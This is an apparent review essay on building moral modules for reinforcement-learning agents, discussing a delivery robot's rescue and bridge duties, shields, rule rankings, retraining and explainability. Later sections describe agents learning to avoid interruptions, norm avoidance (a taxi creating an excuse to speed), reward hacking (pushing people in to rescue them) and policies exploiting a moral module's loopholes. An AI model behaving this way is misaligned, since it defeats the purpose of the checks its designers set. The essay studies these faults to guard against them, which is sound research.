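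Even when the robot can resume its delivery after a rescue, the delay can teach a task policy to avoid rescues. Suppose one route takes 6 steps and passes a dangerous shore, where half of all trips involve a rescue that adds 10 steps. A safer route takes 7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shore route is worth 0.590 without a rescue and 0.206 with one, or 0.398 on average. The safer route is worth 0.531. A robot that learned from its actual delivery times would therefore avoid the shore and help nobody there.

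Whether this happens depends again on the learning rule. Langlois and Everitt build on a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions but that a similar method called Sarsa doesn't. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will make the best move next. Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes, so the time the robot spends on rescues lowers the estimated value of the route along the shore. Q-learning would keep valuing that route at 0.590 and send the robot past people who might need rescuing. For moral goals, then, a task policy that ignores the moral module can be better than one that has adapted to it.

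### Telling the policy which moves are permitted

To avoid retraining the robot for every new shield, a developer could give the task policy the list of permitted moves as an extra input. The policy would train with many different lists, so that it learned what to do when a move was missing. It could then work with a moral module built after its training, provided that the module's restrictions resembled those in its training.

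The list for the current square isn't enough, though. At the fork in the example, every move is permitted, so the list doesn't show that the left route is blocked one step later. The robot goes left, finds "forward" missing from the list, and turns back. At the fork it gets the same full list, so it goes left again.

The policy could escape this loop if it remembered the obstacle, but it would have to find the obstacle first. Trying the left route, finding it blocked and then going right takes 10 steps in total, which is worth 0.387. If *p* is the probability that the left route is blocked, trying it first is worth 0.729(1 − *p*) + 0.387*p*. Going right immediately is worth 0.478, so a robot with a memory should try left first unless *p* is above about 73%.

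To do better, the policy needs to know at the fork which moves the module will permit later. Two bridges, each open or closed, give only four combinations to practise with, while 20 places that the module might close independently give over a million. A neural network doesn't have to see them all, but the developer has to guess which kinds of restriction future modules will impose.

With this design, the task policy can be trained without the actual moral module, but it depends more on the module when the robot runs. An ordinary shield only has to evaluate the robot's next move, whereas this module must send the policy a forecast of its later verdicts, which the policy must take into account when choosing a route.

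### Planning again with a world model

The robot could also replan whenever its restrictions change. It would need a world model, which predicts the next state and the reward for each move. The planner solves the shielded Bellman equation again with the currently permitted moves. In the example, it removes "forward" from the square on the left route, recalculates the values, and sends the robot right, without new training.

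A planner can also distinguish a short delay from a permanent obstacle if its model predicts how people move. Suppose the robot is one step along the left route, with three steps to go if the way clears and nine if it turns back. It should wait if its model predicts that the person will leave in fewer than six steps, and otherwise take the detour. A robot with the old values waits in either case.

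However, the planner needs the shield to determine which actions are permitted in each future state it considers. On a seven-by-seven grid where nobody else moves, that means at most 49 verdicts. Neufeld and colleagues' theorem prover took about a millisecond per decision, so 49 verdicts would take about a twentieth of a second. But if the planner checked every sequence of eight moves separately, with six options at each step, it would need about 1.7 million verdicts, which would take roughly half an hour. A well-designed planner reuses verdicts for states it has already checked, but each additional person walking around still multiplies the number of states.

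The verdicts also have to cover situations that the planner has only predicted. If the model wrongly predicts that the bridge will be clear, the module will approve a route that the shield later blocks, and the robot will have to plan again when it reaches the bridge.

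## Can the moral module decide without knowing the task and the world?

The reason-based agent's moral module depends on knowledge of the map, even though its two rules don't. Each rule is one line long and names a duty, with no reference to a map, a delivery address or a probability. But to find out whether two duties conflict, the module has to work out which moves would fulfill each of them, and for this it relies on networks trained on one particular map. A city therefore couldn't simply write the module once and fit it to any robot.

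### Turning a duty into moves

People usually state duties as types of action, such as protecting somebody's privacy, while an agent acts by doing something more basic, such as dialling a number. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the gap with the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. When outcomes are uncertain, it can be hard to tell whether a particular action belongs to a given type, and they expect this difficulty to be partly philosophical.

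Dargasz found two cases in the bridge world where the moral judge and the robot's networks had the same rule but differed on what it required.

One case concerns the duty not to push anyone into the water. Dargasz programmed the judge to expect the robot to act as a careful person might, staying off the bridge while somebody else is on it and stopping if already there. Training rewarded the bridge-guarding network only for finding moves that knocked somebody into the water, so it rates every other move as safe, including a step that brings the robot right up to a pedestrian.

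This disagreement changes which situations count as dilemmas. Suppose the robot is at the northern end of a bridge three squares long, a pedestrian is on the southernmost square, and somebody is drowning on the far side. The network treats stepping onto the bridge as fulfilling both duties, whereas the judge treats it as violating one to fulfill the other. The rules are identical, but the ranking between them matters only under the judge's interpretation.

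The other case arises when several people are in the water. The judge expects the robot to head for whoever fell in first, but the rescue network is rewarded when no one is left in the water, so it steers the robot to whoever is nearest.

Neither reading is better in every case. Suppose Ana fell in ten steps ago and Ben has just fallen in. The robot can get Ana out in four moves or Ben out in two, and then needs six more to rescue the other. If people drown after exactly 15 steps, Ana has five left. Going to Ana first saves both, Ana after four moves and Ben after ten. If the robot goes to Ben first, Ana drowns, because it would not get her out until the eighth move.

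Suppose instead that anyone in the water has a one in ten chance of drowning at each step, however long they have been there, so it no longer matters who fell in first. Going to Ben first saves 0.9² + 0.9⁸ people on average, or about 1.24, while going to Ana first saves 0.9⁴ + 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.00. The right way to carry out the duty depends on how people drown, which the rescue rule doesn't include.

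The judge's corrections can't settle such disagreements, because the robot ignores any correction that names a duty it had already recognised. In Jahn and colleagues' design, the moral module checks whether it had already permitted the right type of action. If it had, it forwards the correction to the part that chose or approved the wrong move. That part still has to learn from the correction.

Dargasz suggests two ways to align the networks more closely with the judge. People could rate the robot's behaviour, and the robot could learn a reward function from the ratings, so that the same source of guidance shapes both its rules and its actions. Or engineers could write each duty in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and derive the reward from the formula. A formula might let the robot discover better ways of rescuing people than its judge would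 think of, whereas ratings would favour methods that people recognise as rescuing. Dargasz proposes starting with a formula and revising it in response to feedback. This seems sensible, but the network would still need an environment to practise in.

Dargasz also suggests finer rules, such as one specifying whom to rescue first. These would move part of the disagreement from the network to the reason theory, where it could be corrected.

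### Conflicts that no ranking can settle

Some conflicts exist in the rules themselves, as when one rule requires what another forbids. Designers can look for these before an agent is put to work. Others arise only from the circumstances, because there is too little time or space to do everything, or because doing one thing makes another impossible. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that nobody can anticipate all of these, and that an agent needs to know its situation and its available actions to resolve them. The dilemma at the bridge is of this kind, because the two duties conflict only when somebody stands in the way.

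Jones and colleagues give an example in which ranking the duties doesn't help, because the conflict is between four instances of the same duty. Pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and a drone ship with orders to protect them can reach only one in time. Over 1,000 simulated attacks, the researchers compared going to the closest ship, going to the ship with the highest likely ransom, and choosing a ship by both its likely ransom and the chance of arriving in time. Using both prevented the largest losses on average.

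They then supposed that headquarters had sent a memo saying that more merchant ships now carried water cannons and could defend themselves. A drone ship that ignored the memo sometimes protected ships that didn't need protection and left others exposed. The duty was the same, but the right way to act on it had changed because the ships had changed.

A reason theory has the same gap. If two people are drowning on opposite sides of the river, the rescue rule applies to both, so ranking the rules can't determine whom to rescue first. Jahn and colleagues' version of the logic explicitly leaves several instances of one rule unranked. Dargasz's robot leaves the choice to its rescue network, which sends it to the nearest person first.

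### Rushing to the rescue whatever the odds

Dargasz also tested the trained robot in the random version of the bridge world, where a collision knocks somebody into the water only half the time and drowning is also random. Each test had 1,000 episodes, all starting with a dilemma in which a pedestrian was directly in the robot's path and somebody was in the water beyond. The robot detected the conflict and went to the rescue in every episode, because its ranking does not depend on the probabilities.

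| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues | People pushed in | Estimated rescues lost by waiting one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 | 76 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 | 79 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 | 124 |

(Dargasz writes that only the randomness was new, but the thesis's appendix lists a larger map with three bridges for these tests, so the exact set-up is uncertain.)

The last column is a rough calculation, not a test result. If the person in the water has a 0.10 chance of drowning at each step, waiting one step loses about a tenth of the rescues. The true loss is probably smaller, because a robot that waits doesn't have to spend time pulling out people it has pushed in. The count of rescues is also slightly uncertain, because it is based on the rewards the robot receives for emptying the water. The robot may have earned some of these in episodes where the first person drowned and it saved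 only the pedestrian it had knocked in.

By these figures, at the lowest chance of drowning, waiting would have meant at most 76 fewer rescues and about 456 fewer people pushed. At the highest, it would have meant at most 124 fewer rescues and about 450 fewer people pushed. Whether waiting is better depends on how bad a push is. A push is less bad than a death, since the robot often gets the victim out again, but weighing the two requires these figures, which the robot's rules cannot take into account.

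Greater danger doesn't always strengthen the case for rushing, either. The results fit a rescue in which the person faces the risk of drowning about two and a half times (0.9 to the power of 2.5 is 0.77, and 0.7 to the power of 2.5 is 0.41). For a rescue of that length, rushing helps most when the chance of drowning is about 0.29 per step, saving about 12 more people in 100 than waiting. At a chance of 0.9, it saves fewer than one more in 100, because nearly everyone drowns whatever the robot does.

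Random outcomes also expose a weakness in the shield. Dargasz reused the bridge-guarding network from the original map, where every collision knocks somebody into the river, so the network rated collisions as almost certain to do so. A network trained on the random version would probably learn the true probability, 0.5. But the shield blocks only moves rated above 0.8, so it would let every collision through. The module would then find no dilemma, because walking into the pedestrian would count as compatible with both duties. The limit of 0.8, which was a technical setting on the old map, would now determine whether the robot may take an even chance of knocking somebody into the river.

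### Should the odds affect the ranking?

Dargasz defends the robot's constancy as a form of moral robustness, meaning that morally significant changes in behaviour should be proportionate to morally significant changes in circumstances. A robot that maximises reward may fail this standard by switching from waiting to rushing at an arbitrary point, whereas the reason-based agent treated chances of 0.10 and 0.11 alike.

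However, reacting too little is also disproportionate, and the reason-based agent avoids overreacting to changes in the odds only because it never reacts to them. Dargasz accepts much of this criticism, conceding that people may resent the ranking more when most rescues fail, and that there may be a point at which a change in the odds matters morally. Dargasz objects to a threshold that nobody chose.

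Dargasz is also wary of showing the judge the test results, because the odds in a simulation are specific to one artificial map and the ranking could overfit to them. This argument is weaker on a real river, where frantic movements suggest that a swimmer has less time left than a calm one. Dargasz agrees that such evidence should inform the judge.

A judge without this evidence still relies on assumptions about the world. Putting rescue first is easier to defend if people in the water usually have little time, or if collisions usually do little harm. A fixed ranking leaves these assumptions unstated, which makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

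Dargasz outlines a way to bring the odds into the reason theory, though the robot doesn't yet use it. Horty's logic allows rules whose conclusions are about the priority of other rules. The robot could learn two of these:

- If some safe move keeps the expected return of the rescue above a threshold, the bridge rule outranks the rescue rule.
- Otherwise, the rescue rule outranks the bridge rule.

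The threshold would then be part of the robot's stated reasons, where people could see and object to it. Dargasz calls such numbers "ethical hyperparameters" and argues that programmers shouldn't choose them alone. The judge should have a say, and should also be free to leave the odds out.

We can apply the two rules to an example without discounting, where the expected return is the chance of saving the person. The person must survive two steps if the robot rushes and three if it waits, and the threshold is 0.72. When the chance of drowning at each step is 0.10, waiting saves the person with a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729, so the robot waits. When it is 0.11, the probability is 0.705, so the robot rushes. The robot's behaviour again switches suddenly, but now because of a threshold that somebody has chosen.

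Another problem is that the rules compare waiting with a fixed threshold instead of with rushing. If the chance of drowning is 0.9, waiting saves one person in 1,000 and rushing saves ten. Waiting falls below the threshold, so the robot would push the pedestrian to raise the swimmer's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. A rule based on the difference between the two survival probabilities would avoid this. Either kind of rule needs estimates of how long the swimmer will last, how far away they are and when the bridge will clear, so a module with such rules can't be written once for every river.

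### Should duties always outrank the delivery?

The module can reach its verdict without knowing anything about the package, including its address, because both duties take priority over the delivery in every situation. Dargasz points out that researchers have largely accepted this strict priority as a basic requirement for moral machines, though it is an assumption open to debate.

The map on which somebody is stuck in the water but can't drown tested that assumption. There, the reason-based agent left the package for later instead of taking the slightly longer route past the delivery point. It could hardly have done otherwise, because once the rescue duty applies, the rescue network chooses every move and has no information about the delivery.

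Dargasz thinks the robot ought, all things considered, to have delivered the package on the way. The person was in no danger and would have waited only slightly longer, and delivering packages is what the robot is for. If the person were drowning, many people would strongly reject the detour. Dargasz suggests that designers may want a robot that behaves acceptably while doing its job, rather than one that always does what is morally best.

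The module can allow the detour without any information about the task, including the delivery address. Suppose the fastest rescue takes 8 moves and the module permits any rescue within 12. The task policy stays in control until the robot has just enough moves left to meet the deadline, and then the rescue network takes over. If the route past the delivery point takes 10 moves, the robot can deliver the package and still arrive in time.

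The drawback appears when the delivery point is far away in the opposite direction from the person. The task policy heads for the delivery point, and after two moves the robot is ten moves from the person with ten moves left before the deadline, so the rescue network takes over and turns it round. The person waits four moves longer than necessary, and the package is no closer to its destination. To prevent this, the module has to calculate whether the robot can finish the delivery in the time allowed, which requires the package's destination.

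The moral module may also need to know what is in the package. Delivering insulin could justify a longer delay in helping someone in the water than delivering shoes could, at least when that person is uncomfortable but not in danger. A module with one fixed allowance for delay treats the two deliveries alike.

Dargasz proposes letting the reason theory contain not only moral reasons but also practical ones and other kinds, such as etiquette. The judge would then teach the robot case by case what it ought to do overall. This would handle the detour, but the verdict for a given position on the map would depend on the address, so the module could no longer run separately from the task. Jahn and colleagues allow influence in the opposite direction, since their moral module passes the task part any conflicts it can't resolve.

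### What different moral theories require of a module

How much a moral module needs to know depends partly on which moral theory is right. The view that best suits a separate module is Robert Nozick's, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights are side constraints rather than goals. Someone whose goal is to minimise rights violations would violate one person's rights to prevent several violations by others, but a side constraint forbids this whatever good it might do.

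A shield can enforce such a constraint with little information, because whether a step would knock a pedestrian into the river doesn't depend on the package or on how many people are drowning. But a robot built on this view would put the bridge rule first, the reverse of what Dargasz's judge taught. The doctrine of doing and allowing, which Dargasz discusses separately, holds that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. A robot built on it would also put the bridge rule first, since it would cause a push but only allow a drowning, as people fall in whether or not a robot is there. Philosophers dispute the doctrine, but if it is correct, it counts against the ranking that Dargasz's robot learned.

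Even side constraints require some knowledge of the world, because almost everything people do carries a small risk of harming someone. Nozick recognised that it is hard to say how great a risk must be before imposing it violates a right. The designer of a shield faces the same question when choosing a limit such as 0.8.

Critics call absolute rules fanatical because following them regardless of the consequences can lead to catastrophe. Dargasz gives the standard example of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is hidden. A strict rule against torture forbids torturing him even if thousands will die. The objection also applies to a robot that always puts rescue first. The label *B* is true whether there is one person on the bridge or five, so the rules would let the robot knock five people off the bridge to reach one.

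A common reply is that a constraint holds until the harm of obeying it becomes great enough. A module built on that view could handle ordinary cases with simple rules, but it would have to estimate harms to recognise the exceptions, and it would need more than two labels.

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an action depends only on its outcomes. A late package is a bad outcome, though usually a minor one, so it belongs on the same scale as a drowning. On this view, task and moral decisions are not deeply different, and a module that weighed outcomes properly would need all the information the task policy has. The single-policy agent that learned to wait at the bridge is closer to this ideal. Many consequentialists still recommend simple rules where calculation is slow or unreliable. They could accept a separate module as a practical tool, but they would evaluate it by its results,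 including the test figures that Dargasz hesitates to show the judge.

A simulation by Jones and colleagues suggests that rules and weighing can be used together. In it, a drone ship with urgent orders to return to base is 20 nautical miles from port when a report arrives that a sailor has fallen overboard between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship can safely go back only about 10 miles. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 such scenarios with policies that weighed the rescue against the return. Some of these policies balanced the two reasonably overall, but they sometimes turned the ship for home after it had spotted the sailor.

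Jones and colleagues regard this as a breach of duty, because many people think a rescuer who has seen somebody must try to save them. So they tried a policy that gave up the search when fuel ran low but always completed the rescue if the ship had spotted the sailor. It did nearly as well on both counts. They didn't survey people about the case, so they base the duty on their reading of earlier work and on intuition, though probably few sailors would disagree.

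A moral module could enforce the second half of that policy using only the label "sailor spotted". To enforce the first half, it would have to decide how long to search, so it would need to know the fuel level, the distance to port and the urgency of the orders, which are all facts about the task.

### Is there an overall "ought"?

Dargasz writes that the robot ought, all things considered, to make the detour, which assumes that moral and practical reasons can be compared. Normative pluralists deny this. They hold that morality, law, self-interest and other standards each have their own "ought", and that when these conflict, there is no further fact about what someone ought to do all things considered.

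Jahn and colleagues appeal to this tradition in arguing for separate modules, and they refer to Spencer Case and Jonathan Dancy, but neither writer's work easily supports their argument. In *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (2016), Case poses a dilemma for pluralists. If every coherent standard gives people reasons, then an arbitrary code, such as the customs of a criminal gang, does so just as morality does. If only some standards do, pluralists have to explain what makes those special, which is hard to do without appealing to a more authoritative standard.

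Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) creates a different difficulty for the module. Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The fact that a pedestrian is on the bridge is normally a reason for the robot not to walk into them, but it may be a reason to go ahead if the pedestrian is a stunt performer waiting for the robot to knock them into the water. Jahn and colleagues' case for a reusable reason theory depends on the assumption that reasons typically stay the same from one setting to the next, and that a new setting only adds exceptions.

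Horty has replied to Dancy that rules with exceptions can explain such reversals, because one rule can cancel the force of another in special circumstances. But a designer would still have to work out which exceptions a new city needs and get the labels to detect them. If reversals are as common as Dancy thinks, that will be most of the work in moving a moral module.

The dispute over pluralism bears more directly on strict priority. A robot can make only one move at a time, so it needs a way to choose when its duties conflict with its delivery. If pluralists are right, a designer who always puts duties first has only picked a way to break ties, because there is no overall "ought" by which to judge that choice. If Case is right, the choice can be wrong, and it may be wrong on that map, where the robot leaves the package for later.

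## What has to be retrained when the norms or the surroundings change?

One correction from the moral judge can give the reason-based agent a new rule or a new ranking, but it doesn't change the networks that turn duties into moves. Those networks and the task policy learned from one map. If a city changes its rules, or people start falling into the river somewhere else, an engineer has to work out which parts of the robot are out of date. Dargasz tried two changes to the map and compared the retraining each agent needed.

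### Moving the danger and moving the obstacle

Both experiments used maps with two bridges. In the first, a person walks along the southern shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. The rescue network had trained there for 7,000 episodes, the task policy for 3,000 and the bridge-guarding network for 50,000 one-step episodes. A person ended up in the water in 537 of 1,000 test episodes, and the robot collected 536 rescue rewards. Dargasz then moved the dangerous spot to the northern part of the right bridge. The robot kept heading for the old spot, so Dargasz trained a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and replaced only the old rescue network.

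In the second experiment, a person stands still on the left bridge, and a robot trained with the shield on has learned to take the right bridge. Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge and tested the robot first with its old parts, then with a new bridge-guarding network, and finally with both that network and a new task policy trained under the new shield.

| Change | Agent | Deliveries | People pushed | Rescue rewards | Episodes with somebody in the water |
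|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot moved | Reason-based, old parts | 1,000 | 0 | 99 | 396 |
| | Reason-based, new rescue network | 1,000 | 0 | 417 | 396 |
| | Single-policy, old | 1,000 | 7 | 61 | 791 |
| | Single-policy, retrained | 1,000 | 0 | 817 | 817 |
| Blocked bridge switched | Reason-based, old parts | 1,000 | 438 | – | – |
| | Reason-based, new guarding network | 586 | 0 | – | – |
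| | Reason-based, new guarding network and task policy | 1,000 | 0 | – | – |
| | Single-policy, old | 477 | 195 | – | – |
| | Single-policy, retrained | 1,000 | 0 | – | – |

An episode can include more than one rescue, which is why there were 417 rescue rewards in 396 episodes. Repeat rescues could mask a few failures in that total, but the improvement on 99 is far too large to be in doubt.

When the obstacle moved, the robot with its old parts delivered every package and detected no conflict between its duties, so neither figure showed that it was pushing people. Its rules were still correct. The bridge rule applied whenever somebody was on a bridge, but the guarding network had trained only with a person on the left one, so it rated the step onto the right bridge as safe and the shield didn't block it.

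With a new guarding network, the robot made 586 deliveries but probably hardly ever crossed the bridge. It doesn't need to cross when it starts on the southern shore, and Dargasz describes it going astray and wandering into the water when it started on the northern one. With the old parts, the robot had pushed people 438 times, presumably in most of the episodes that needed a crossing, and it now failed in a similar number of episodes, 414.

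The old single policy failed in 523 episodes on the same map. If its starting positions were similar, it must have failed in some episodes where it didn't need a bridge. Dargasz suggests that learning all the objectives together made it very sensitive to the situations it was trained on. That may be right, but the reason-based agent also used convolutional networks, which process the map as a grid, while the single policy was a plain feed-forward network. Some of the difference may therefore come from the type of network rather than the use of modules.

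### How much work did the modules save?

After the first change, the reason-based agent needed 7,000 new training episodes. The single-policy agent needed 30,000, plus a new calculation of its ethical weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2. After the second change, the single-policy agent needed another 30,000 episodes, and its weight rose from 1.95 to 2.49.

Most of the gap after the first change exists because the single policy trained for longer in the first place. The rest comes from selective retraining, since replacing only the rescue network saved 3,000 of the 10,000 full-length episodes, and all 50,000 one-step episodes, that retraining the whole reason-based agent would have taken. Dargasz also trained a new single policy each time, and continuing to train the old one might have been quicker. A designer who had set the weight to 3 at the outset would have been above the minimum on all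 of these maps.

Dargasz concedes that neither change required fundamentally different behaviour, and that networks trained on enough different maps could have handled both. A rescue network trained with people falling in all over the river might not have needed replacing. Selective retraining is more useful for changes that the designer didn't foresee.

Replacing only the rescue network also preserves behaviour that engineers have already tested, because the guarding network still gives exactly the same estimates. A retrained single policy might treat pedestrians on the bridge differently even though only the dangerous spot had moved, so engineers would have to test all of it again.

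### Which parts does a change affect?

A part of the robot becomes outdated when its moves have different results than before or when another part restricts those moves differently. The table applies this test to the reason-based agent. Dargasz ran the two experiments on changed surroundings and argues by analogy with them for the rows on new goals and new constraints. The rows on rankings and delivery addresses follow from how the agent works.

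| Change | What to train | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New moral goal | A network for that goal | It takes over completely, then hands control back to a task policy that still knows the way |
| New moral constraint | A guarding network, then the task policy under its shield | The shield may block the task policy's usual route |
| New ranking that puts a goal above a constraint | Usually nothing | The goal's network already ignores the shield |
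| New ranking that puts a constraint above a goal | Possibly the goal's network, with the shield on | The constraint may now block its usual route |
| People fall in at a different place | The rescue network | It learned the way to the old place |
| Somebody blocks a different bridge | The guarding network, then the task policy | The old estimates of risk are wrong, and correct ones block a different route |
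| New delivery address | The task policy | Only its reward has changed |

The first row assumes that the task policy trained from starting points all over the map, as Dargasz's did. In any row, an engineer may also have to extend the labels if the new rule depends on a fact that the robot can't yet detect.

A new ranking of the rules can leave the robot stuck, even though Baum and colleagues designed the judge's feedback to refine that ranking directly. Suppose a city decides that not pushing people comes before rescuing them. One person is standing still on the left bridge, another is drowning on the far side, and the right bridge is free. The rescue network was trained without a shield, so it leads the robot to the left bridge, which is the shorter way. There the two duties conflict and the rule against pushing takes priority, so the task policy takes over and moves the robot one step right,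 towards the free bridge. In this new position the rescue network picks "left". That move is safe, so the duties no longer conflict and the rescue network regains control. The robot steps back and repeats the cycle until the person drowns.

Dargasz's experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the judge always put rescue first. Training the rescue network with the shield on would solve it on this map. (An engineer would also have to delete the old ranking by hand, since the published algorithm only adds rankings.)

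Dargasz warns that it may be difficult to work out which networks a change affects. The test counts can help. People pushed without any detected conflict suggest a fault in the guarding network, missed rescues suggest one in the rescue network, and missed deliveries without any pushes suggest one in the task policy. But one fault can hide another. On the map with the switched obstacle, the task policy made all 1,000 deliveries and seemed flawless until a working guarding network stopped it from walking into people. Engineers therefore need to repeat all the tests each time they replace a network, preferably in a simulation.

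### Switching a norm off

Designers of single-policy agents also have a way to handle changing norms. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give the merchant agent a separate set of Q-values for each norm. To suspend a norm, the designer sets its weight to zero. The designer may need to adjust the remaining weights, but doesn't have to repeat the slowest part of the calculation.

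In one test, a norm forbade the merchant to cut wood, but after 15 steps a permission allowed the merchant to cut some if it had none. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second, and then obeyed the ban again.

This works only for norms that the agent has already learned. It may also have another limit, because the Q-values in the formula are those of the policy learned with the original weights. Suppose a robot has learned never to cross a bridge that would shorten its route, and the city then lifts the ban. The old value of stepping onto the bridge reflects what the robot used to do next, which was perhaps to turn back at once, so the short cut may still look worthless. The merchant test didn't raise this problem because cutting a tree takes a single move.

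The initial calculation also took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for one pair of conflicting norms on the merchant's small map. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore dropped it when they moved to deep learning and a larger game of Pac-Man. They also returned to a single combined reward, because the standard software for deep reinforcement learning doesn't support several objectives. They searched for good penalties by trial and error.

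The search worked well for the simple ban on eating ghosts. The agent ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with more than 3.6 for agents trained on points alone. But each set of norms had its own search of 100 trials, with five new policies trained in each trial. For the hardest sets, training one policy took 20 million steps, or about five hours on one processor core, so one search took roughly 2,500 core-hours.

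A new norm can make a different learning algorithm preferable. When Neufeld and colleagues added a duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, which conflicts with the ban, agents trained with deep Q-learning won 18% of their games, while those trained with proximal policy optimization won 82%.

### Training order and training together

Shielded training requires the bridge-guarding network to be trained first, whereas Dargasz trained it last in the main experiment. If the bridge rule outranks the rescue rule, the rescue network should also be trained after the guarding network.

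It is less clear when the judge should correct the robot. The shield needs the bridge rule, but the robot needs a task policy before the judge has any moves to correct. One solution is to train a rough task policy, let the judge correct the robot, retrain the policy under the resulting shield, and then have the judge correct the robot again. The second round of corrections matters because the retrained robot will take new routes and may meet situations that the judge has never seen it in.

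Dargasz would prefer to train all the networks together, adding one whenever a correction introduced a new duty. This would use experience more efficiently, since each batch currently trains only one network. The system would classify each new duty as a goal or a constraint, partly from its wording. A duty to pull people out "as fast as possible", for instance, must be a goal. Moves made while the task policy was in control could also train a safety critic, a network that learns to estimate the risk of breaking a constraint.

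If the critic and the task policy train together, the shield keeps the robot off the left bridge once the critic has learned that it is dangerous, so the critic gets no new evidence about what happens there. If the person then leaves, the critic could go on treating the empty bridge as dangerous. Dargasz's guarding network avoids this problem because it trained separately, on random positions in a simulation, where it could try any move without hurting anyone. In joint training, the task policy would also learn under a shield that kept changing, so it might have to unlearn routes several times.

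### Obeying the wording and defeating the purpose

Retraining a task policy under a shield can introduce a new fault called norm avoidance. The learner satisfies the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose, typically by bringing about an exception and then using it. Alcaraz observed this in the self-driving taxi that waited until evening to have an excuse for speeding. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common problem for methods that teach norms to learning agents.

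People also avoid rules this way. Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some observers thought happened partly because people wanted to get around the limits on going outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it, so the same act can be avoidance in one case and innocent in another.

Alcaraz's definition tries to capture that difference without referring to intentions. It concerns an agent that acts against a norm's wording while an exception applies. The agent has an excuse if something outside its control caused the exception and no compliant route leads to its goal. It also has one if it caused the exception itself on a compliant route to another legitimate goal, and had no compliant way to get there without causing it. Otherwise the act counts as norm avoidance. (The formal definition reads as though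 the agent needed both excuses, but Alcaraz's examples make sense only if one is enough.)

Reward hacking is a related fault, in which an agent scores well on a badly chosen reward but does poorly at what its designer wanted. For example, a rescue network might push people in so that it could rescue them. In norm avoidance, the agent may do its job very well, but not in the way the norm was meant to ensure. Alcaraz thinks agents trained on explicitly stated norms are especially prone to norm avoidance, because it is hard to predict which of the behaviours allowed by an abstract rule will be most rewarding. Agents that learn from demonstrations of good behaviour should be less prone to it, as long as nobody in the demonstrations is avoiding a norm.

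Training a task policy against a fixed moral module pushes the policy towards exploiting the module's loopholes, because the module's verdicts are part of the surroundings the policy learns to act in. If some sequence of moves leads the module to permit a short cut that it would otherwise block, that sequence earns a higher return, and the learning algorithm will favour it. The loophole stays open because the module isn't updated during training.

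Improving a guarding network's accuracy makes its mistakes harder for a policy to exploit. This doesn't help against norm avoidance, because the module is already applying its rules correctly and the rules themselves have a gap.

### Three safeguards

Alcaraz proposes three safeguards, all of which give the agent extra value estimates. These predict violations, acts against a norm's wording, and exceptions. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if it made one move when another would have made the exception less likely. Each safeguard then ranks the agent's aims in strict order:

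- **Lex** first minimises violations, then acts against norms whose exceptions the agent caused, and only then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and then to minimise all acts against a norm's wording, whoever caused the exception.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives the agent for causing an exception on a compliant route to another goal.

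Alcaraz tested Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O on six small examples in which every move has a fixed result. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six. Lex did so in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. In one example, an obstacle blocks a self-driving car's road. This lifts the ban on driving on the pavement, but the car could also take a longer route. Lex drives on the pavement because the car didn't cause the obstacle, while Lex-C and Lex-O take the longer route.

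Lex-C and Lex-O behave differently in an example where an agent manages energy. The agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. One of its goals is to leave some of that energy for its neighbours, and doing so entitles it to buy. Lex-O then buys, but Lex-C doesn't. Alcaraz thinks buying is correct but accepts that others may disagree, and by their standard Lex-C would have the perfect score.

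These results show that the safeguards carry out Alcaraz's definition in simple cases. They are weaker evidence that the definition identifies the right behaviour, since Alcaraz built the examples from the definition's own conditions. The test for responsibility is also strict. A tram that waits for a passenger in a wheelchair makes itself late, so it counts as responsible for any exception that results from the delay. Lex-O could allow for this, but only if the designer had listed helping passengers as a goal.

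The reason-based agent's judge would also struggle to catch norm avoidance, because it evaluates one move at a time. When a late tram speeds, the judge can't tell whether the tram broke down or waited at a busy stop to pick up more passengers. To distinguish the two, an engineer would have to add a label that records why the tram is late. The judge could then teach a rule against speeding after a deliberate delay. That new constraint would make the shield stricter, so the task policy would have to train again, and it might find another loophole.

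## Does the division explain what the agent decided?

If the robot pushes someone into the river, that person will want to know why, and so will an engineer looking for loopholes. The reason-based agent can explain part of the decision, because its moral module uses explicit rules and can show which ones applied. But a task policy or a rescue network chooses the actual move, and neither uses reasons that a person can read.

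### What each module can show

Dargasz stores the robot's reason theory as a graph in which some points stand for facts, others stand for duties, and each rule is a line from a fact to a duty. While the robot runs, a display puts red circles around the true facts and the duties the robot accepts as binding, and blue circles around the rest. In the bridge dilemma, the display shows red circles around both facts but around only one duty, rescuing, and it shows the learned ranking as text.

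The normative supervisor from Pac-Man can show more of the reasoning, because its theorem prover considers the rules for and against a conclusion. To prove that the rules forbid going north, it must first find a rule with that conclusion whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, each of which must either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule. A log marks each rule as applicable, discarded or defeated, so an engineer can see which exceptions were available and why they failed.

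Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO shows whose argument won. If the exception that lets taxis stop on the road fails, investigators can see whether the reason was nearby parking, a fast road or an off-duty taxi.

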